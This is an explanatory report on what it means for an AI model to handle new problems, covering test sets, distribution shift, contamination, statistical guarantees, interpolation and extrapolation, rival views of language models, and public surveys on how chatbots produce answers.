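# What the public, policymakers and AI researchers mean when they say a model can handle new problems

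## What "handling something new" means

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. People outside the field who hear that an AI system can handle new problems usually expect more than this, for instance that it can cope with situations nobody prepared it for. The two meanings overlap, but the same test result can be strong evidence for one and no evidence for the other.

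### Training data, test sets and distributions

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called its training data, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The training data for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly text, including web pages, books, computer code and many exercises with worked answers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit these examples.

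A good fit to the training data proves little by itself, because a model can achieve it through memorisation (storing details of particular examples). Developers therefore hold back some examples, called the test set, and try the model on them after training. Google's *Peril of overfitting*, a lesson in the company's introductory course, describes the aim as good predictions on "new, previously unseen data". A model that does well in training but badly on the test set has overfitted. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes this as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models.

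A distribution is the population of cases, with their frequencies, that the examples come from. Suppose a school publisher owns 10,000 arithmetic problems, shuffles them, trains a model on 9,000 and tests it on the other 1,000. The 1,000 test problems are new to the model, but they have much the same mix of topics, sentence lengths and number sizes as the 9,000. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A lecture notebook from Western Washington University says that one of the foundational assumptions of machine learning is that unseen data comes from the same distribution as the data set in hand.

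For decades, language researchers asked for little more than that, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022). Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, other studies showed that models with such high scores did poorly when the text came from another genre, the sentences got longer or the same problem was formulated slightly differently. Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on. *How do we generalize?* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns from one hospital's medical images and then has to read another hospital's. The second hospital's images are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than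 the training data.

A test can also fail because of contamination, which is information about its answers reaching the model by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The most obvious form is an exact copy of a question in the training data, but there are others. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones, so the older questions were not really unseen.

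### One word problem, changed four times

Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 8 to her brother. How many does she have left? The answer is 3 × 12 − 8 = 28. Suppose a model's training data included thousands of problems like this one.

Suppose a model is asked how many oranges Omar has left after he buys 4 bags of 9 and gives 7 to a neighbour. If that exact problem never appeared in training, it is *a new item* of a familiar type. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls success on such items local generalisation, meaning handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense enough supply of examples. His example is a classifier that tells cat pictures from dog pictures after seeing many of each. An item can be new in this sense whether or not it falls inside the region that the training examples enclose, as one geometric definition of interpolation requires.

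Next, keep the arithmetic and change the circumstances. Maya's problem arrives in Icelandic, or as a photograph of a crumpled worksheet, or full of typing errors, or with a stray sentence about what the pencils cost. These are *new conditions* for a familiar task. Hupkes and colleagues write the distribution of questions x and right answers y as a product,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x),

and in all these variants only the first factor changes. Different questions turn up, but each still has the answer it always had. This is covariate shift. The second factor can change too. Let Maya buy 3 dozen bread rolls in a bakery where a dozen means thirteen, and the right answer becomes 31, although the words are ones the model has met many times with the answer 28. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the name concept drift for this and gives the example of a negative word that slang turns into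 praise.

For language models, the conditions include how answers are marked. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a benchmark's distribution as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. For example, a teacher might accept the answer "Maya has twenty-eight left", but a script that accepts only the numeral "28" would reject it.

It is often hard to establish that conditions are new to a given model. *OODBench* (2026) calls the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution data ill-defined for large models that handle images and text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) created a clear case by taking a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with practically no typing errors, and adding typing errors to the stories used to test it. A commercial model trained on much of the web has probably already met typing errors,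 Icelandic and crumpled worksheets. Outsiders can seldom check, because the developers of large models often keep the training data to themselves, as Hupkes and colleagues complain.

To set *a new kind of task*, Maya's teacher lays the 28 pencils on a table and starts a game without explaining it. Maya can move pencils and watch what happens, but she has to work out what the moves do and what counts as winning. Knowing when to multiply and when to subtract doesn't help her. Chollet calls this end of the scale extreme generalisation, which covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. He places broad generalisation between the two ends, such as a robot's ability to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

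People decide where one kind of task ends and another begins. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point, stating that the data do not contain tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates tasks that lie between those seen in training from genuinely novel ones, yet every task in its experiments is a linear relationship. A task seems less new the more broadly it is described, so sceptics and enthusiasts can nearly always choose a description that supports their view.

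It also matters who the task is new to. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is to situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, which is to situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Suppose a developer hears that a pencil game is coming and trains the model on a thousand home-made table games. The teacher's game is still new to the model, but much less new to the model and its developer taken together.

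The last example starts with Maya's 28 pencils and repeats one rule: halve an even number; triple an odd one and add 1. The sequence begins 28, 14, 7, 22, 11 and reaches 1 after eighteen steps. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 this way. A child can follow the rule, but mathematicians have tried for more than eighty years without proving or disproving the conjecture, so it is *an unsolved problem*, new to everyone.

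Of these four, unsolved problems have no place on Chollet's scale or the one in Rohlfs (2022), because both measure distance from what the system has met before, not from what humanity knows. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) orders generalisation by increasing abstraction: across samples, distributions, domains, tasks, modalities (text, images, sound) and finally "scopes", meaning complex applications that need semantic understanding. Rohlfs expects performance to fall as the situation moves further from training, and notes that the field has no universally accepted vocabulary.

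The two distances can differ a great deal. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model learns single facts from several experts and can then answer questions that chain two facts together, which no single expert could answer. A question nobody has answered may need only familiar steps in a new combination. The reverse case appeared with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about covering every link of a network exactly twice with closed loops. Yet its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, was low enough to puzzle OpenAI. The score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress the record of a long session, so much of the shortfall came from the set-up. Even so, the model had done better on the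 unsolved problem than on games that people can learn by playing.

### Who tends to mean which

Researchers who say a model "generalises" without further detail most often mean that it handles new items. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, the goal is accurate predictions on "new examples drawn from the same underlying population". When researchers mean new conditions, they tend to add "out-of-distribution" or "robust". Usage varies, though. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers with 619 generalisation experiments and found no real agreement on what kind of generalisation matters.

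Members of the public probably have something closer to a new kind of task in mind, judging by what is written for them. Nienhaus (2025), *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*, a Bielefeld University press article about the paper by Ilievski and colleagues, opens with how people adapt to "completely new situations" and quotes one of the paper's authors on how AI systems "handle the unknown". Another author, Benjamin Paaßen, says there that the word means "completely different things for AI and humans". *AI and cognitive sciences*, an account of the same paper by the telecoms company Orange, says that a person who has seen one black cat will recognise an orange cat as a cat, and that AI cannot yet do this. That is defensible as a claim about learning from a single example, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI fails to recognise orange cats, which is false.

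For a regulator, "something new" probably means new conditions, because an official who approves a diagnostic system based on one hospital's images has to consider whether it will work at other hospitals. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, observe that even standard evaluation assumes that use will resemble the benchmark, and that the score can mislead when use differs.

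This allocation is preliminary. It is based on textbooks, writing for the public and what a regulator's work would seem to require, none of which is evidence of what people in these groups believe. Surveys, experiments and legal texts could well change it.

### Process, product and operator

Part of the confusion comes from the word "generalisation" itself, which can mean an activity, its result or the use of that result. Ilievski and colleagues, twenty-five authors from AI and cognitive science, distinguish these three meanings.

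As a process, generalisation means building general concepts or rules, usually from examples. It has three varieties. Abstraction is working through many problems like Maya's and arriving at the rule "multiply the groups, then subtract what went away". Extension is applying that rule to more situations. Analogy is adapting it to a different context, such as debts instead of pencils.

"Generalisation" can refer to what the process of generalising produces, which may be an explicit rule, a typical example to compare new cases with, a stored set of examples or a probability distribution.

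As an operator, generalisation is the product applied to new data, and this is the sense that statistical theory covers. Ilievski and colleagues, adapting a phrase from the information theorist Thomas Cover, say that generalisation begins where memorisation ends. One of the theory's measures is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can fit perfectly however they are labelled. Rohlfs illustrates it with a spam filter. There are 2⁵⁰ ways, about a quadrillion, to sort 50 emails into spam and not spam. A filter with a VC dimension of 50 can reproduce any of them, so a perfect fit to those 50 emails is no evidence that it has learned to recognise spam.

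The theory also yields a guarantee, though a weak one. Rohlfs gives a standard formula for the number of training examples m that suffices for a model type with VC dimension d, a tolerance ε and a permitted risk of failure δ:

mε²/8 = d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ).

With d = 50, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, m is about two million, so it takes about two million training emails to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the filter's error rate on new emails is within five percentage points of its error rate in training. Rohlfs calls such worst-case guarantees effectively uninformative, and neural networks do far better in practice. The guarantee also holds only for new emails from the same distribution as the training emails. Ilievski and colleagues write that no guarantee exists in general for out-of-distribution cases.

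The paper mainly contrasts people with machines. In its account, people abstract from a few examples and form sparse concepts that they can recombine and apply in other domains. Statistical systems extract patterns from very many examples and form probability distributions, which fail on tasks too far from the training data. The paper also points out that people bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution has supplied, so "a few examples" somewhat understates what they learn from. Still, the two processes produce different results, which behave differently on new cases. That is a good reason not to assume that a machine that matches a person on familiar questions will also match that person on unfamiliar ones.

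The paper grew out of a workshop in May 2024 and appeared in a journal in September 2025, so its claims about what machines cannot do predate newer models. Its summary table, which allows only "achieved" or "not achieved", marks statistical methods as failing at learning from a few samples, robustness to shifted data, and compositionality (combining known parts into new wholes). In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a newer model's results on the puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester.

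This doesn't require the largest commercial models either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model, with limited hardware and no internet access. It scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22 on the older ARC-AGI-2. No weights were trained on the test games, so anything the system learned about a game's rules came from playing it and keeping notes.

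These systems work out unfamiliar rules from little evidence after training on enormous amounts of data. Their developers also knew in advance what sort of game to expect, so the games were newer to the models than to the developers. People still acquire their abilities from far fewer examples than machines do, but this difference no longer limits what a trained system can do with a handful of examples.

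### What "90% on unseen questions" supports

Suppose a company states, truthfully, that its model scored 90% on unseen questions, and that these were the school publisher's 1,000 held-back problems.

We can infer from the sentence that, barring contamination, the model should solve about 90% of new problems from the same collection, give or take two percentage points depending on which problems are drawn.

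A model's 90% score on 1,000 problems can be badly misleading about how it will perform under new conditions. If 50 of the problems contained typing errors, the model could have failed all 50 and still scored 90% by getting 900 of the other 950 right. A school whose pupils mistype every question would then see a score near zero.

The score doesn't directly show whether the model could learn the teacher's pencil game, because all 1,000 problems were of one kind. If each question had been a game with its own undisclosed rules, the same 90% would be impressive. Strong scores on a wide range of benchmarks don't establish that a model can handle something new either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's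 benchmark index.

A test with an answer key cannot include unsolved problems. Guessing whether a model can or cannot solve one is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol settled an old conjecture, although its first puzzle-game scores gave little reason to expect that. To learn whether a model can settle the Collatz conjecture, someone has to ask it for a proof and check the proof.

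## What mathematics says about interpolation and extrapolation

Under two conditions, a score on held-back questions comes with a mathematical guarantee. As *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) sets out, the questions must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the model must not depend on them. Let s be the share of n questions that the model answers correctly and a its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over the whole distribution. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the two can lie far apart:

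P(|s − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives a margin of about 1.358/√n. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives this margin for any score between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000, it is 4.3 percentage points, so if a model gets 90% of the school publisher's 1,000 problems right, its true accuracy is between 85.7% and 94.3%, with 95% confidence.

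The usual statistical approximation gives a margin of about two points, because results vary less from sample to sample when nearly all of them are right. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this and holds whatever the true accuracy is. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) uses bounds that do account for the variation. With that paper's constants, an observed error rate of 10% on 1,000 items gives an upper bound of about 12.5% on the true error rate, compared with 13.9% from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

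Halving a test's margin of error takes four times as many questions. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* estimates that a margin of one percentage point takes roughly 15,000 questions, and notes that thousands of papers a year treat improvements of that size or smaller as important.

### When the guarantee lapses

The calculation does not depend on how the model works, so it would also apply to a person or an animal, but only while both conditions hold.

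Developers often reuse the same test, which breaks the condition that the model must not depend on the questions. Suppose the publisher tries 20 models on its 1,000 problems and wants 95% confidence that all 20 scores are within the margin. The margin grows from 4.3 to 5.8 points, even if nobody changed a model after seeing a score. The problem is worse if developers do change models in response to scores. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a developer who sees only the total score could recover every answer in about a thousand attempts by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises. Dive into Deep Learning calls the general problem adaptive overfitting, but adds that the worst-case analyses may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice.

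The guarantee also stops holding when the distribution changes, because a is the accuracy only on the distribution the test problems came from. Suppose 80% of the questions from the publisher's customers resemble the test problems and the other 20% are of a different kind, on which the model's accuracy is b. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × b, which could be anything from 72% to 92%. More test problems from the old collection would not narrow this range.

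Hoeffding's inequality can help detect a failed assumption. If a model's scores on two 1,000-item tests differ by more than about 9.4 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. However, as *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* points out, a gap that large doesn't identify which assumption failed. The second test might come from another distribution, or the answers to the first might have leaked.

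### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learning method can cope with every kind of problem. People sometimes take them to mean much more than this, for instance that no general-purpose learner can exist.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with an example about oatmeal. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones. Any rule the person follows makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three of the histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, whether it predicts more of the same or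 the opposite.

The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight in the average, which amounts to assuming that yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this equal weighting presupposes a world in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified it. A weaker result still holds, which is that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

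Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, seem to have a useful bias towards simple patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Almost all conceivable data sets are incompressible noise; fewer than one random string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. Real data sets, however, compress well, and the paper found that networks also favour simple patterns, including in fields they were not designed for. When tables of airline delays and advertising clicks were reshaped into "images" and fed to networks built for photographs, the networks favoured the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured simpler number sequences, and so did versions of it with random, untrained settings.

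Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning method takes two inputs, the data and an assumption about the problem at hand, and is justified relative to that assumption. They prefer this to relying on a general claim that the world is orderly. On either view, the theorems give no reason to expect a particular model to fail on a particular new problem, because they concern all logically possible problems, most of which nobody will ever meet.

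### Inside and outside the convex hull

Interpolation is predicting between known examples and extrapolation is predicting beyond them. If a model has seen problems with 2 to 12 boxes of pencils, solving one with 7 boxes is interpolation and solving one with 20 is extrapolation.

When an example consists of several numbers, "between" needs a definition. The usual one relies on the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the examples. A point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

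x = α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N, where every α is at least 0 and they sum to 1.

Suppose the training problems were 2 boxes of 2 pencils, 12 boxes of 2, and 2 boxes of 12. Plotted as points, these problems are the corners of a triangle, which is their hull. A problem with 10 boxes of 10 falls outside it, although the training problems include both smaller and larger values of each number.

With more numbers per example, nearly everything falls outside. Take N training points and one new point, all with d independent coordinates drawn from continuous distributions. On one coordinate, each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The new value therefore lies within the training range with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1), and the new point does so on every coordinate with probability

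((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d.

For N = d = 1,000, a new point has a 99.8% chance of falling within the data's range on any single coordinate, but only a 13.5% chance of doing so on all of them together. The convex hull of the data has no volume, because 1,000 points always lie in a flat space of at most 999 dimensions, just as three points in a room always lie on a plane. The probability that the new point falls in the hull is therefore zero.

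Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun built a general argument on this effect in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, this threshold is about eleven trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) derives sample sizes that also grow exponentially with dimension for several other distributions.

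Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections, since photographs are not random points in a ball. These were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour pictures) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell towards zero as they included more pixels. They then replaced the pixels with the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent each image, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and measured the share again.

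| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even if real images vary in only a few ways, such as lighting and viewpoint, new images may still fall outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data along a curve, which has only one dimension of its own. The single dimension didn't make interpolation more likely, because a curve that bends through many dimensions has a hull that extends through all of them.

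They conclude that today's models almost always extrapolate and that, since those models do well, being inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will perform. This is a convincing criticism of the hull, but very little credit to the models, because even a near-copy of a training example can count as extrapolation. In the example with 1,000 points, moving a training point slightly in almost any direction takes it out of the hull. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) makes the related point that not every case outside the hull is out-of-distribution. The publisher's 1,000 held-back problems could all lie outside the hull of the other 9,000 and still come from the same distribution.

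The hull is more useful for data with fewer columns. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, analysed 109 public data sets and found that separating test cases inside the hull from those outside helped to assess how well models generalise. They also saw a weakness in the definition, because a case just outside the hull but close to known examples can be easier than one inside it where there are hardly any examples.

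### Distance to the nearest example

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had looked for interpolation in the wrong space. For example, two training examples might lie at the ends of a line, with the test examples between them. If two artificial neurons each respond most strongly near a different point on the line, plotting one neuron's response against the other's turns the line into a curve. The hull of the two training examples is now the straight segment joining the ends of the curve, so the test examples, which lie on the curve, fall outside it.

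Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined their last hidden layer, the 128 numbers from which each network makes its final decision. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these 128 numbers into 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then reconstructed them. Four or eight numbers preserved enough information for the original network to classify images from the reconstruction. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The result does not apply to the hidden layer itself, where the hull problem remains.

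When each image was represented by 16 numbers, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so those inside could be compared with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly much more reliably than hull membership did. Whether an image was inside or outside the hull, the network tended to classify it correctly if it was close to a training image and was more likely to make an error if it was far from all of them. The main exception, under some distance measures, was a type of network that performed poorly on CIFAR-10 anyway.

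Both arguments therefore count against using the hull, though they disagree about the word "interpolation". The disagreement is mostly about which numbers should describe an image, and mathematics doesn't settle that. *Over-parameterization* (2022) still reports significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot finds the opposite after compressing to eight dimensions. The compressed space also keeps only what the classifier needs. A network trained only on the ten digits might well place a handwritten letter inside the hull, even though letters are a new kind of input for it.

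The finding about distance is more useful, but it has limits too. Some test images may be isolated because they are scrawls that anyone would find hard to read, so distance may not be what causes the errors. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. For text, there is no agreed way to measure distance. Two word problems can share almost every word but need different arithmetic, while a problem translated into Icelandic is still the same problem, though almost every word has changed.

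### The other meaning of interpolation

In learning theory, a model also "interpolates" when it fits its training data exactly. This meaning doesn't depend on where a new case lies, so a model that interpolates in this sense can still be given a case far outside the hull of its training data.

Dive into Deep Learning notes that large networks can fit even random labels exactly, yet can generalise well when trained on real labels. Textbooks long treated an exact fit to the training data as a sign of overfitting.

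The nearest-neighbour rule, an old method, shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. It stores all training examples and gives each new case the label of the closest one. It makes no errors on the training data, provided no two examples coincide. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough data, its error rate on new cases is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. A few wrong labels in the training data spoil predictions only for nearby cases.

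For neural networks, much depends on which of the many perfectly fitting solutions the training finds. A bound that Goldblum and colleagues use makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the n training cases by no more than

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the trained model. Take 50,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels, a perfect fit, and δ = 0.05. If the model compresses to 1,000 bits, its error rate on new cases is at most about 8%. If the labels were coin tosses, the model would have to store about one bit for each, so K would be around 50,000 and the bound would rise to 59%, which is worse than guessing. Both models fit perfectly, but only the one with a short description carries a guarantee. The number of adjustable settings in the network doesn't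 appear in the formula.

This guarantee, too, covers only new cases from the same distribution.

### When extrapolation comes with a guarantee

The usual theorems give only weak guarantees for cases beyond the training data. They bound the error on the new distribution by the error on the old one plus a penalty for the distance between the two. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) explains that more training data does not reduce this penalty. The penalty also grows with the number of dimensions, so the bounds are informative only for small shifts. Models in scientific computing often do much better than these bounds suggest.

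Adcock and colleagues explain part of this for a class of very smooth functions, called holomorphic, which near every point equal a convergent power series, for complex inputs as well as real ones. Suppose a model learns a function of one variable from examples between −1 and 1. By a known result that they build on, polynomials can predict its values out to ±ω if

ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ,

where ρ measures how far the function remains smooth in the complex plane. Take 1/(1 + x²), a gentle hump that is perfectly smooth for every real x. Its value of ρ is 1 + √2, because it blows up at the imaginary number i, and so polynomials can follow it only to about ±1.41. A person looking at the graph would see no reason for the limit.

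Errors in the data restrict this further. At ω = 1.25, the bound on how much a polynomial of degree n can magnify them is n × 2ⁿ, or about 21 million for degree 20. Lower-degree polynomials magnify errors less but converge more slowly. Adcock and colleagues have now shown that, with very many variables, stable extrapolation can keep the same order of convergence as prediction within the training range, provided the function is smooth enough and most variables matter progressively less. This holds for any test distribution within the permitted region, even one wholly outside the training range. They stress that their guarantees apply to specially constructed networks and that holomorphy is a strong assumption, and no one has shown that answering questions in English is a function of this kind.

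One can also extrapolate from one population to another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) notes that no method can generalise to arbitrary new populations, so somebody has to assume which changes are likely. It assumes that future differences will resemble those already seen, only larger. If a model's error rate is 10% at one hospital and 20% at another, continuing the trend as far again gives 30%. The method therefore penalises differences in error rates during training, even if this makes the model do worse at the first hospital. In a test with coloured digits, colour was a better clue than shape in training but became misleading afterwards. The penalty led the model to rely on shape.

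Ord (2024) argues in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that the two familiar terms leave out a case. If all known points lie on a line, a new point off that line is neither between them nor further along. Ord calls predicting there hyperpolation. Simplicity can offer some guidance. For example, the number 400 in the curve cos(√(x² + 400)) looks arbitrary, but the curve could be a slice, at y = 20, through the circular ripple cos(√(x² + y²)). The full ripple is simpler than the slice, which is a reason to believe the curve comes from it. The guess could still be wrong, since infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve.

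### Rival views of language models

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in the essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models perform "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. Its output can be new, but on this view it is still drawing on remembered text instead of working out an answer from principles. Kambhampati's main evidence was that GPT-4 could solve some block-stacking puzzles but did far worse when researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that doesn't affect conventional planning software. Kambhampati recommended pairing language models with separate programs that check their proposals.

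Chollet's scale, which runs from local to extreme generalisation, classifies the task rather than the mechanism. Below the local level he places programs that need no generalisation, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by trying every possible move. He associates the local level with "known unknowns", variation that the developer expected, and the higher levels with "unknown unknowns". In 2019 he placed most machine learning at the local level, and Bonnasse-Gahot thinks the results on distance fit this view well. High scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are hard to explain if the newest models generalise only locally, although the developers knew roughly what sort of game to expect.

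A third view is that recombining known parts is enough to produce something new. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* demonstrated this on a small scale in 2025, with a model that chained facts from different experts. Arithmetic supports this view. If a proof has 20 steps and each step applies one of 50 known rules, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences, and a training set could contain only a tiny fraction of them. Any proof that a computer can check, including proofs of previously unproved theorems, consists of permitted steps from a fixed list.

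Ord was more sceptical in 2024, arguing that great human works sometimes leave the space of existing works altogether and that the best generative models seemed not to. Ord found it suggestive that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That evidence no longer holds now that GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture. However, there is no agreed way to measure whether the proof left the space of existing ideas or recombined them.

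Ord also gives an example that is hard to classify as interpolation or extrapolation. Some models turn a photograph into a short film. They have no data on what happens after any single photograph, so they must extrapolate in time. But they were trained on films, each showing how an opening image continues, so continuing a new photograph resembles what they have already practised. The same may be true of a language model that has practised on thousands of proofs or games and then meets an unfamiliar problem. Whether solving it counts as interpolation depends on whether one considers the problem alone or alongside the problems the model trained on.

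The retrieval view is most useful when it makes a testable prediction, such as that changing the names in a problem will ruin a model's performance. Tests on altered problems can show whether such a prediction is wrong. If the view's defenders broaden "retrieval" to include finding the right 20 steps among 10³⁴ possible sequences, it no longer rules anything out.

### What "it only interpolates" can mean

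If interpolation means that new questions fall inside the convex hull of the training data, models do not interpolate on ordinary high-dimensional data, though they do on some compressed versions of the same data. Whether a question falls inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the model will answer it correctly. Interpolation in this sense is barely defined for language models, because a sentence becomes a point in space only after someone chooses a way to turn it into numbers, and the midpoint between two sentences may not correspond to any sentence.

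If saying that a model "interpolates" means that it fits its training data exactly, the claim is usually false of large language models. Many different words can follow the same opening, so even a very good model cannot predict all of its training text. Many image classifiers do fit their training data exactly, but a model that does so can be either excellent or useless on new cases.

The phrase may also mean that the model becomes less reliable as questions get further from its training data. This is a sensible hypothesis, and evidence from small image networks supports it. But it needs a stated measure of distance, and the word "only" adds nothing to it. Errors that increase with distance don't imply that there is a point beyond which the model always fails, and people also make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

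Finally, someone may mean that the model only recombines what people already knew. Even if this is true of every result a model has produced, the model might still be able to solve an open problem.

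## Surveys of how people think AI models produce answers

Most chatbot users will pick an explanation of how a chatbot answers if a pollster offers them a list. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults. They weighted the sample to be nationally representative and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their published data, gives the replies to a question about what the AI is doing when it responds to a prompt.

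| What the AI is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

The accurate description is that the model guesses the next words. 28% of people chose it, hardly more than the 25% expected if everyone had picked at random among the four options. The 45% who chose the database are too many to be explained by random picking. The shares add up to 100%, so people who had no idea either had to pick an option or are missing from the results.

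Experience with chatbots made almost no difference. Among regular users, 44% chose the database answer and 27% the accurate one. If the regular users are the about 30% of the sample who used chatbots at least sometimes, their margin of error is around six points, so the poll could have missed a small advantage for them but not a large one.

Frequent users did do better on the question of how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 51% knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI has made up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Slightly more non-users than users got this right (52% against 49%), which the reanalysis calls surprising, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

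### What each belief implies about new problems

A chatbot that only looks up exact answers can answer a question only if someone has stored the answer. Maya's problem about 3 boxes of 12 pencils might be in the database. But if each of its three numbers can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, the problem has a billion versions, and nobody would store them all. Someone who believes a chatbot works this way should therefore expect it to fail on most new items, even very easy ones.

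The same person should expect the answers that do arrive to be as accurate as the database. *How do people think AI works?* raises this expectation as a concern because it encourages people to trust invented answers. For this report, it matters as much that believing a model looks up its answers leads people to underrate it on unfamiliar problems. Since the same belief leads them to overrate the model on factual questions, it cannot be classed simply as too optimistic or too pessimistic.

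A script of prewritten responses would be even more limited, and a model's ability to write a limerick about a user's own dog is evidence against it. A hidden human writer could handle any problem a person can, but not as quickly as a model responds. People who correctly answer that the model predicts the next word still don't know whether it can solve a problem that is new to it, because those predictions can be poor or excellent.

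The database answer also has some basis, because many AI products search for documents and then write an answer based on them. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). People who mostly encounter AI in a search engine have some reason to think it looks things up.

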